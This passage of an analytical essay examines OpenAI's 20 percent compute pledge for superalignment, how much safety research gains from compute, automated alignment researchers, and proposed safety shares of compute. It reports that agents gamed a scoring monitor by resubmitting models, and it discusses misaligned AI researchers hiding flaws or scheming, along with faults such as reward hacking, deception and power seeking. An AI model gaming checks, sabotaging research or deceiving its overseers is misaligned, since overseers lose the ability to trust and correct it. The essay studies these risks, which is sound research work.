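| Work on aligning superintelligence gets the promised total by July 2027, on any schedule | Open until July 2027 |
| All AI safety work gets at least 20% over several years (Kwon's version) | Open, with no clear deadline |
| Safety gets 20% of all compute as the company grows (the headline version) | Broken if only superintelligence alignment counts; unknown if all safety work counts |

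The conclusion about the team is the most certain, because all of Kahn's sources agreed on it and the team no longer exists. It is also the least damaging to OpenAI, because the company never quite promised the team 20 percent.

OpenAI's best defence on the yearly 20 percent is that other teams made up the difference. Those teams would have needed to use nearly a fifth of the July 2023 compute on aligning superintelligence while executives refused extra chips to the group that OpenAI had called its main bet on the problem. This is possible but hard to believe, and OpenAI has not claimed it in any detail.

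A late increase in compute could not have raised the first year's average to 20 percent either. Suppose that for the first ten months, work on the problem received 2 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. To average 20 percent over the full year, it would have needed 110 percent of that compute in each of the last two months.

Whether OpenAI provided the yearly 5 percent is less clear. Kahn's account alone doesn't rule it out, but The New Yorker's figure makes it unlikely. Two percent of OpenAI's compute in early 2024 would equal 5 percent of the July 2023 amount only if the company had two and a half times as much compute by then, and the July 2023 amount already included chips on order. A modest contribution from other teams could also have made up the difference.

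If OpenAI may deliver the compute at any time before July 2027, none of the evidence from 2024 shows a breach, because the company could have planned to deliver most of it in the final year. There is good reason to doubt that it had such a plan. The team never learned of one, and a company that intended to spend heavily on this research in 2027 would be unlikely to want to lose both of the team's leaders and break up the team in 2024. Leike's timeline did put most of the work in the final year, but he expected the team to spend the earlier years working out which methods to use. OpenAI made that preparation harder by turning down the team's requests.

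OpenAI could still meet this version of the promise with a small share of its compute. Its capacity at the end of 2023 is a rough stand-in for the amount it had secured by July. By Epoch AI's estimates, a fifth of that capacity for all four years equals about 82,000 H100-equivalents running for one year, or under 5 percent of what OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do in a year. If the company owes only a fifth of one year's compute, the share is little more than 1 percent.

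OpenAI may already have reached these amounts through its ordinary alignment research. Keeping the promise this way would still be less valuable than the promise seemed in July 2023, because the compute would come after OpenAI had released several generations of more capable models.

Kwon's version of the promise is probably the easiest to keep. It doesn't define safety work or set a date for providing the compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can show that the company has broken it.

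### Which records would settle it

OpenAI could resolve most of these questions with documents it presumably has:

- A list of the chips it was running or had on order on 5 July 2023, with delivery dates. This would fix the base.
- The quarterly compute budgets for every team since then, with the type of chip, and the usage logs for the same period.
- The flex requests from Superalignment and other teams, with the decisions and the reasons for them. If OpenAI refused everyone at a similar rate, the refusals would look more like a general shortage than neglect of safety.
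- A list of the projects outside Superalignment that OpenAI counts towards the 20 percent, and how much compute each one used.
- Any internal document that defines the 20 percent or sets a schedule for it.

The date on that last document would matter a lot. A schedule from 2023 that put most of the compute in the final year would be strong evidence that OpenAI had not ignored its promise, though it would also raise the question of why nobody showed it to the team. A schedule written after May 2024 would be much weaker evidence of what the company originally meant to do.

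## How much safety research gains from more compute

If the Superalignment team got 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, a full 20 percent would have given it ten to twenty times as much. Its research output would not necessarily have grown in proportion, because extra compute helps only projects that are short of it. Some safety projects need thousands of chips, while others need a few people and a single GPU.

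### Work that needs many chips

Some researchers train a model with a deliberate flaw, such as a habit of lying about its goals, and then check whether safety techniques can find or remove it. The compute needed depends on when they add the flaw. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Training a finished 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens, a step called fine-tuning, takes about 300 GPU-hours if each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 15,000 times as much, or about 4.4 million GPU-hours. Fine-tuning is enough for many experiments, but a study of how flaws arise during the original training may require training a model from scratch, perhaps several times.

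Interpretability is the study of the calculations inside a model. One chip may be enough to study a small model, but for a large one, researchers have to spread the model over many chips, run it on a great deal of text, record its internal activity and often train further models to make sense of the recordings. They may have to repeat this for each new version.

AI-assisted oversight, in which AI models help people judge the answers of other models, multiplies the compute needed for training. If two models debate an answer for three rounds and a third then gives a verdict, each answer requires seven extra model calls, and training may involve millions of answers.

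Evaluations need more compute when the failure they test for is rare. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million tasks, a developer must run about 3 million tasks. If each task takes one GPU-hour, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would need about four months.

### Work that needs few chips

Deciding which dangers to test for and working out what a result implies about future models mostly take thought, not compute. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this work "conceptual alignment research" and distinguishes it from experiments. Mathematical theory also needs little compute, and researchers can try out many training methods on models small enough for one GPU.

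The amount of compute a safety project needs can change as it develops. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the researchers then need far more compute to find out why. A small budget may therefore be enough to start a line of research but too small to finish it.

### What twenty times the compute could buy

A formula that economists use for production gives a rough idea of the gain:

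output = compute^a × labour^(1 − a)

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output depends on compute. When a is 0.3, for example, 1 percent more compute gives about 0.3 percent more output. If the staff stays the same and compute grows twentyfold, output grows by a factor of 20^a. The last column of the table shows how much larger the staff would have to be to match that gain without extra compute.

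| a | Output with 20 times the compute | Staff needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.3 | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 4.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.7 | 8.1 times | about 1,100 times |

At a = 0.3, a safety team would gain more from four times as many researchers than from twenty times the compute. At a = 0.7, no realistic amount of hiring could match the gain from that much compute. Nobody appears to have measured the value of a for safety research, and it must differ a lot between types of work such as theory and large evaluations.

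The formula also makes compute and labour look easier to substitute for each other than they are. Extra chips add nothing if the team is too small to use them, and a team that needs 4.4 million GPU-hours for one training run can't complete it with a tenth of that.

### The plan to turn compute into researchers

The table assumes that all the labour comes from people. If AI agents could do the same research, a developer could use compute to run more of them, so labour would grow along with compute. Twenty times as much of both gives twenty times the output for any value of a.

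This was the reasoning behind the 2023 pledge and the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI planned to build. Leike told Filan that people would ask this system to figure out how to align superintelligence. The plan depends on several premises:

- AI can do alignment research about as well as people before it becomes too powerful to control.
- People can recognise good research even when they could not have produced it. Leike told Wiblin that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research.
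- The first automated researcher is trustworthy, or people can at least get honest work out of it.
- Many copies running at once produce more useful knowledge than a few.
- Each generation of AI can help people to align a slightly more capable successor, and this continues to work all the way up to superintelligence.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the first premise in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, soon after the announcement. He pointed out that an AI that can do alignment research at a human level is already an AGI. A company with such a system could also use it for capabilities research, so the copies doing safety research might have little time before a more dangerous model arrived. This is a reason to reserve compute in advance, but also not to rely on the plan alone.

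### Who checks the work?

The most detailed criticism of the second premise comes from four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if the agents never try to deceive anyone. Researchers can't safely test whether a very capable AI is aligned by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how far it applies. People are often bad at such judgements, and agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

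Agents can also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Running many copies of a model doesn't solve this, because the copies share training data and are likely to make the same errors. Suppose ten studies support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, that chance is 10 percent, and a hundred more studies with the same assumption would not reduce it.

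The time people need for checking also limits how much compute can speed up research. If checking takes a fifth of a project's time and agents do everything else 20 times faster, the whole project goes only about four times faster. Even with unlimited compute, it couldn't go more than five times faster unless the checking became quicker.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and learn to predict how those agents behave on tasks that people can't, or they could improve AI-assisted oversight. Both are still open research problems, and both need compute themselves. Capabilities researchers can usually measure directly whether a new model is better, so the same compute may speed up capabilities more than safety.

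### The researcher may be misaligned

A misaligned AI doing safety research could sabotage the work, for example by hiding a flaw in the next model. Bowkis and colleagues set this danger aside to focus on honest errors. Carlsmith treats it as one of the main obstacles and argues that developers can either prevent AIs from scheming (secretly working against them) or find ways to get safe, high-quality research from AIs that scheme.

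Carlsmith still thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. His conditions include enough time, data, staff and compute, and solutions to the problems of scheming and evaluation. On this view compute is necessary, but it would be a serious mistake for a developer to use all its safety compute to run agents and neglect ways to check them.

### An early test with one measurable goal

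Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have begun to test the idea. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models, with little human help, to remove faults such as political bias. A test of automated research on a more basic problem followed a month later.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Researchers scored each method from 0, if the strong model did no better than its teacher, to 1, if it reached its full potential. Two people spent seven days on methods from earlier research and reached 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

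The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics tasks (0.94), but less well on coding tasks (0.47). Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. It tested only one method there and used a simple score, so this is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale. But it shows why a team needs enough compute to check whether a promising result holds on a large model.

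### The August 2026 experiment

A broader test followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, four other agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent:

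1. chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result;
2. submitted its code to an AI monitor, which rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model;
3. trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200, a chip with the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory;
4. sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring and shared the result with the other agents.

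Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closed. A method that raised a model's result from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, closed half the gap and scored 0.5. Each fault had three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores across them. This mean is zero if any one score is zero, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark.

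| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
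| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds sure of what it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

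### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults, from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

The contest was uneven, because the agents could learn from roughly 150 attempts per fault, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85 percent of the gap on average, against 20 percent for the average human proposal. But the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which Anthropic also reports and which is a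 fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people then refine the best ones.

Agents still cost much less than researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Excluding the cost of the training chips, five agents working for 48 hours would cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn in eight hours.

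### Limits of the experiment

Chen and colleagues later changed the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title fits the evidence better because the agents worked only on faults that people already knew how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about research where no such measure exists, so the experiment hardly weakens their argument.

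The check on side effects was weak. According to Anthropic's summary, the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but scores on a test of instruction-following fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. There were so few test questions that a method could usually pass unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that a future agent might try harder to avoid detection.

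They also tried a harder case, in which the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples. This is more encouraging than the April result on Claude Sonnet 4, but the score covers only the ten faults, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

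### How much compute did it take?

At half an hour each, 1,601 attempts take about 800 GPU-hours of training. All of Anthropic's chips could do that in under three seconds, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the company's fleet at the end of 2025. The 800 GPU-hours don't include the compute for running Claude and scoring the models, but even several times as much would be tiny for a large developer.

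For this kind of research, a 20 percent share of compute would be far more than a team could use unless it ran a huge number of agents. Chen and colleagues say that human researchers' time limits progress on these faults, and the agents helped by doing some of the researchers' work.

Chen and colleagues expect compute to matter more for harder faults. Some may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and researchers would need many such runs to observe them reliably. With runs that long, five agents could no longer try about 150 ideas in two days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

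### Chips, people or access?

Recent statements from the field more often name people as the main shortage. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. MATS Research reports in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital with more capacity?* that even organisations with money had too few senior researchers to supervise the many promising junior candidates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of hiring evidence, reaches the same conclusion about technical research.

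These sources set out to study hiring, so they were likely to find a shortage of people. Many of the organisations they cover are also small and work outside the large developers. Leike, who said in 2024 that his team was struggling for compute, worked at a large developer, where researchers had access to large models and ambitious plans for them. Small organisations may therefore be short of people while safety teams at large developers are short of compute.

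Agents may change the balance, though perhaps less than the August experiment suggests. MATS Research reports that senior engineers use AI tools much better than junior ones because they notice when code is badly designed. If that is also true of research, more agents will create more work for senior researchers, who are already scarce. Similarly, Anthropic concluded from its April experiment that the main limit may move from having ideas to checking results.

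*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the main limit on alignment work is institutional. It criticises the expectation that most of this work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI is capable enough to do it. A developer that expected such a period might save its safety compute for it. If the paper is right, the developer would then lack the organisational capacity to use that compute.

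Some researchers think greater effort of any kind would help a lot. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, wrote, "It seems to me like risk is very elastic to how much people try." But the effort he has in mind includes international coordination as well as investment in safety work, so a developer can't use his view to work out how much compute to add.

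Safety research is also limited by access to models, which more chips or staff cannot provide. At the large developers, some engineers turn safety research into changes to the models that customers use, and they have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS Research says that people outside these companies cannot study this work. In the April experiment, for example, outsiders could have repeated the success on open models, but only Anthropic could discover that the method brought no clear improvement in its production system.

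## How large the share should be

Nobody has measured how much safety research gains from extra compute, so nobody can calculate the right share from evidence alone. The proposed figures come from expert judgement, a comparison with nuclear power, and an economic model whose inputs are mostly assumptions.

### The call for one third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) asked "major tech companies and public funders" to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors are mostly computer scientists, but they include legal scholars and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They released the paper a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain (Reuters, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, 2023), and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

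Scientists from China and the West made nearly the same request in October 2023, the month the paper first came out, after meeting near Oxford for the International Dialogue on AI Safety. In their statement, printed in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D on AI safety". They also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Six of the 19 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, had co-written the paper, so the two requests are not independent.

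Both calls are about money. The Chinese version of the statement makes this clearer, because it refers to research funds where the English has only "AI R&D". Bengio and colleagues' call includes reducing bias and building defences against misuse, and OpenAI had kept much of that work separate from its 20 percent for superintelligence alignment.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" gives several reasons for spending more on safety research. Only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Many of the problems would remain as developers trained bigger models, so they needed their own research. And being unprepared for extreme risks would do far more harm than preparing too early. These are good reasons for a large increase, but they don't explain why the share should be a third rather than a quarter or a half.

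The paper describes a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities" but gives no calculation. If the other two-thirds of the budget went to capabilities research, safety would get half as much as capabilities. The fraction is best understood as a judgement that safety deserves roughly as much effort as capabilities, made by people who thought safety was getting a few percent.

### From a budget to compute

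A third of a research budget can buy very different amounts of compute. OpenAI's research and development expenses for 2025 were an estimated $19 billion, including $8 billion for compute. A third of the total is $6.3 billion. The table shows how much compute this could mean if research used half of the company's chips.

| Part of the safety budget spent on compute | Amount | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
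|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.3 billion | 16% | 8% |
| 42%, the same as for all research | $2.7 billion | 33% | 17% |
| 70% | $4.4 billion | 55% | 28% |

The academics asked for a third of R&D. With a typical mix of spending, that comes to about a sixth of all compute, slightly less than a pledge of 20 percent. Misreporting the request as a third of all compute therefore doubles it.

### An economic model of the choice

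The most detailed attempt to analyse the choice is *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan (2026) asks where extra safety compute should come from and when a developer should use it. The paper is a preprint from November 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the text, and takes responsibility for the result.

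The model covers one developer over a dangerous period of 18 months. At the start, the developer's AI can automate coding, and by the end it outperforms top human experts. The developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. In the model, a catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

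A regulator can change the split to make this catastrophe less likely, within two limits. Customers may lose only a set amount of service, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The model then works as follows:

1. Capabilities research speeds up with the square root of its compute. Halving its share slows progress to about 71 percent of the normal pace at first, and the developer finishes 4.1 months late.
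2. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of this learning needs no compute of its own, because staff also learn from the models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.
3. Danger has two sources. A capable model can do harm in every month it runs, and each step to a stronger model carries a risk of its own. Both grow as AI becomes more capable.
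4. The value of the service customers receive grows with the square root of their compute, and also with the quality of the models.

Three formulas contain most of this:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

danger = (monthly risk + risk per step × speed of progress) × e^(−knowledge)

service lost = 1 − √(customer share ÷ 45%)

The last one applies when all the extra safety compute comes from customers. In the main calculations, Gan lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. This is enough to raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent. Safety researchers then have three times as much compute but learn only 36 percent faster. What they learn halves the danger about every six months instead of about every eight.

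### What each share would buy

Gan reports the results for 5 and 14.8 percent. The remaining rows come from putting other shares into the same equations, which reproduce the published result for 14.8 percent. Every row assumes that the share stays constant throughout the period and that customers give up all the extra compute. The last two columns use different estimates of how dangerous the period would be if only 5 percent of compute went to safety.

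| Safety share of all compute | Customers' share | Service customers lose | Catastrophe probability, from 75% | Catastrophe probability, from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% | 35.2% | 11.5% | 58% | 16% |
| 20% | 30% | 18% | 51% | 14% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 46% | 12% |
| 33.3% | 16.7% | 39% | 39% | 10% |

More safety compute always helps in this model, but each additional point helps less than the last and takes more service from customers. Going from 25 percent to a third, for example, takes another 14 percent of their service and lowers the probability by at most 7 points. No row in the table is best, because how much service to give up is a political choice. Gan picked the 11.5 percent setting.

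The abstract gives a larger benefit for the same 11.5 percent sacrifice, with the probability of catastrophe falling from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent. To get this benefit, the developer has to use most of the safety compute early. Safety's share starts at more than a third of all compute and is back at 5 percent when AI is halfway to its final capability, at about month 15.

Safety compute does more good early, because knowledge gained in the first months reduces the danger in all the later ones. Customers also lose less from giving up compute while the models are weak and the developer has fewer chips. A schedule that changes only once does nearly as well. If safety gets 25.8 percent for about the first year and 5 percent after that, the probability falls from 75 to 52 percent. A constant share of 20 percent reaches about the same level, but customers lose 18 percent of their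 service.

### Customers or capabilities research?

Extra safety compute can also come from capabilities research. Taking a percentage point from that research delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months, or three days. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to each level for longer. On balance, compute taken from capabilities research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than the same amount taken from customers.

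The disadvantage is that customers wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more compute. Gan assumes that capabilities research ends once AI outperforms the top experts, which frees half of the developer's chips. Customers lose a lot from any delay if they can use those chips at once, but much less if they can't use more than their original 45 percent.

The next table compares the two sources when safety already has 14.8 percent. It sets the figures for compute taken from customers at 1.

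| Source of the next unit of safety compute | Danger removed | Service lost | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capabilities research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 1.25 | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| Capabilities research, if customers can never use more than 45% | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.33 |

Compute for safety research can come from customers or from capabilities research, and the two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5 percent of compute. Above that level, the compute should come from customers, and below it, capabilities research should contribute too. But once customers have lost about 30 percent of their service, their remaining compute is so valuable that capabilities research becomes the better source, whatever share of compute customers have.

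The share of compute that capabilities research starts with also matters. If it is above 64 percent, losing a percentage point slows the research so little that the compute for safety research should come from there, regardless of how much customers can use later. Gan applies this to Anthropic's registration statement, a document companies file before selling shares to the public. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 percent for everything else. Gan concludes that Anthropic should free up compute for extra safety research by slowing its capabilities work. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so the share for capabilities research could be below 64 percent.

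The assumption that capabilities research stops at a fixed point is also doubtful. A company whose AI had just overtaken the best human experts might well want to improve it further. The chips would then stay in research instead of going to customers, so customers would lose less from slower research than the model's main case implies.

### Committing before the returns are known

A developer or regulator that promises a share today doesn't know how well safety research will work. Gan uses 13 versions of the model to test how much this uncertainty matters. In some, safety research is less productive, or its findings are less useful for stronger AI models. In others, danger continues after the 18 months, or safety work also makes AI models more capable.

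The regulator must choose one constant split for all 13 versions. In the ten versions where safety work does not improve capabilities, the result is very close to what the regulator could have achieved with full knowledge. At the 11.5 percent limit, the difference is at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe probability. A split costs customers the same whether or not the safety research succeeds, so the regulator knows in advance which splits are affordable. The ranking of those splits by safety also hardly changes.

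Committing early to a safety share has a larger downside if safety research also speeds up capabilities. This capability spillover brings better models to customers sooner, which makes up for part of the service they lost. A regulator who knew this could require a larger share. One who didn't would set the share too low, and the probability of catastrophe would be up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary when customers can use all the freed chips.

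This is a useful answer to anyone who wants to wait for better evidence before setting a number, but it has limits. Gan compares constant shares only with other constant shares. A constant share does almost 7 points worse than the early-heavy schedule, a far larger loss than the one from not knowing the returns. A choice close to the best available can also leave enormous danger. In the version where the danger continues after the 18 months, the probability of catastrophe is above 99 percent even with the chosen split.

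### How far to trust the probabilities

The falls from 75 to 51 percent and from 25 to 14 percent reflect the same proportional reduction in danger. The model adds up danger over the whole period and turns the total, H, into a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−H). The early-heavy schedule reduces H by almost half, whatever its initial value. It would lower a probability of 10 percent to about 5 percent.

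The starting probabilities are judgements taken from other sources. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25 percent from a group of forecasters who were estimating the chance of an AI takeover by 2100.

The usefulness of safety research is also a judgement, and it matters more because it determines how far the probability falls. Gan sets it by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, would lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project had given 40 percent for a different case, a system in which developers must argue that their AI is safe. If the pause lowered the probability only to 50 percent, the early-heavy schedule would lead to 58 percent instead of 51. If the pause lowered it to 30 percent, the schedule would lead to 43. Someone who thinks that safety research achieves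 little should expect little from giving it more chips, and the model can't show whether they are right.

Some other assumptions also affect the results:

- Learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the number of chips. The developer's fleet grows eightfold in 18 months, but a 5 percent share produces no more knowledge per month at the end than at the beginning. This favours early spending, since later chips would otherwise be worth more to safety researchers.
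- Customers value extra compute less and less. If its value were simply proportional to the amount, the same 11.5 percent sacrifice would pay for less safety research, and a constant share would lower the probability only to 65 percent instead of 58.
- There is one developer, which obeys the regulator, and everyone can see how it uses its chips. Rivals appear only as a limit on delay.

The comparisons between policies are more reliable than the probabilities, and the 51 percent should not be quoted as a forecast. When Gan changes how danger builds up over the period, the 63.5 percent threshold stays between 61.8 and 65.3 percent. The threshold varies much more when the value of customer service changes, so even who should give up the compute is uncertain.

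### 25 percent by a score of 205

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong from the same month, ties the share to AI progress. It proposes that developers give safety a quarter of their compute by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. The ECI is a single score for a model's ability, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The strongest public model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169.

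The 25 percent comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of the cost of building a nuclear plant, and 25 is the middle of that range. The 205 comes from a comparison of damage:

1. The Chernobyl disaster cost about $700 billion.
2. The most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably cost $3 billion to $6 billion.
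3. The nuclear disaster was therefore about 120 to 230 times as costly, which is seven to eight doublings.
4. Five ECI points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks AI can complete. ptd assumes that they also double the danger.
5. Seven to eight doublings add 34 to 39 points to 169, which gives a score of roughly 205.

The post fairly describes the danger estimate as heavily simplified and inaccurate. It offers no support for the idea that a model which completes tasks twice as long can do twice as much damage.

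The nuclear comparison has deeper problems. A plant's safety budget pays for things engineers already know how to build, such as containment buildings and backup cooling, while AI safety research is largely an attempt to find out what to build. The classifiers and monitoring that protect a finished model are a closer match for the containment building, but many people would not count those as research. Nuclear regulators also decided what a plant must withstand and let that determine the cost, rather than starting from a percentage. Finally, the nuclear figure is a share of construction costs, and the share of its chips that a developer needs for safety research may be far larger or smaller.

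The better part of the proposal is that it takes effect only if AI becomes much more capable, so a company could accept it now without giving up much. ptd admits that 25 percent would not be enough at that point and values the commitment mainly as a precedent for stronger measures. The trigger still needs work, because Epoch AI can score a model only when it has results for that model. A company might use a model that scores above 205 internally for months before anyone outside knew.

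### Should the share rise or fall?

The forum proposal and the economic model lead to opposite schedules. A score of 205 is close to 210, the score at which AI will outperform top experts, according to one estimate that ptd cites. In Gan's model, the dangerous period ends at that point, and the best schedules found have by then already cut the safety share back to its minimum of 5 percent.

The disagreement is partly about whether early safety research will still be useful later. If what researchers learn from today's models also applies to much stronger ones, early work protects every later model. If it doesn't, a developer needs to save compute for research on the dangerous models themselves. One small sign that results don't always carry over is the training method described in the last section, which worked on small open models but didn't clearly improve Claude Sonnet 4.

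The right share also depends on whether safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. Gan's main case assumes that it doesn't, while better models speed up capabilities research tenfold. To reverse the schedule, so that safety compute grows relative to customers' compute, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period, and even that might not be enough. Only one of the model's 13 versions allows such growth. In that version, safety research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses some of its value.

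Staffing, which Gan's model leaves out, is also a practical argument for a rising share. A safety team of 30 people can't make good use of a third of a large company's chips within a month. A developer that wants to devote a large share of its compute to safety early on would have to hire and train people, or build reliable research agents, before the dangerous period begins.

Gan's schedule puts the most compute into safety at a chosen moment, whereas the share under a fixed-base pledge like OpenAI's falls over time. OpenAI's share would have started to fall in 2023, regardless of what its models could do.

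A constant share lies between these schedules and is easier to explain and check than either. In the model, it loses some of the benefit of early spending, but it doesn't require predicting when the dangerous period will start.

### The case against any percentage

Some people think a share of compute is the wrong thing to promise. A company could give safety research 25 percent of its compute, learn little and release a dangerous model without breaking its promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes an alternative that focuses on the result, in which the company promises to delay any model that has a certain dangerous capability until certain protections are in place. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, users must have no easy way to get that help.

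A company can meet an if-then commitment in the cheapest way it finds, which might take a few good researchers and very few chips. With a percentage commitment, it gets no credit for efficiency. The commitment may even encourage waste, since the quickest way to raise the percentage is to run a pointless experiment on 10,000 chips.

Others object to the timing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes first defining when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Only if AI passes that threshold would companies get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work and wider use of existing AI. The paper favors policies that cost little if the danger never appears and that don't put cautious developers at a disadvantage. A large permanent share would be expensive even if the danger never appeared, and a voluntary one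 would put cautious developers at a disadvantage, because any company that gives up a quarter of its chips helps rivals that don't. A legal minimum for all developers, such as the AI Futures Project's example of 25 percent, would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

Dean and Larsen propose a cap on the other side of the budget, capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example, research that barely improves capabilities grows from 4 to 11 percent of compute, but mainly because the chips freed by the cap have to be used for something. If the main danger is the speed of progress, a cap addresses it more directly than reserving a share for safety research.

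### Why a rough number may still be useful

In an if-then commitment, a company may promise protections that nobody yet knows how to build. When the dangerous capability arrives, the company must either delay its product or persuade itself that weaker protections are good enough. Setting aside a share of compute for safety research beforehand can make the company less likely to face that choice. Companies can make both kinds of promise, and Bengio and colleagues asked for both in the same paper.

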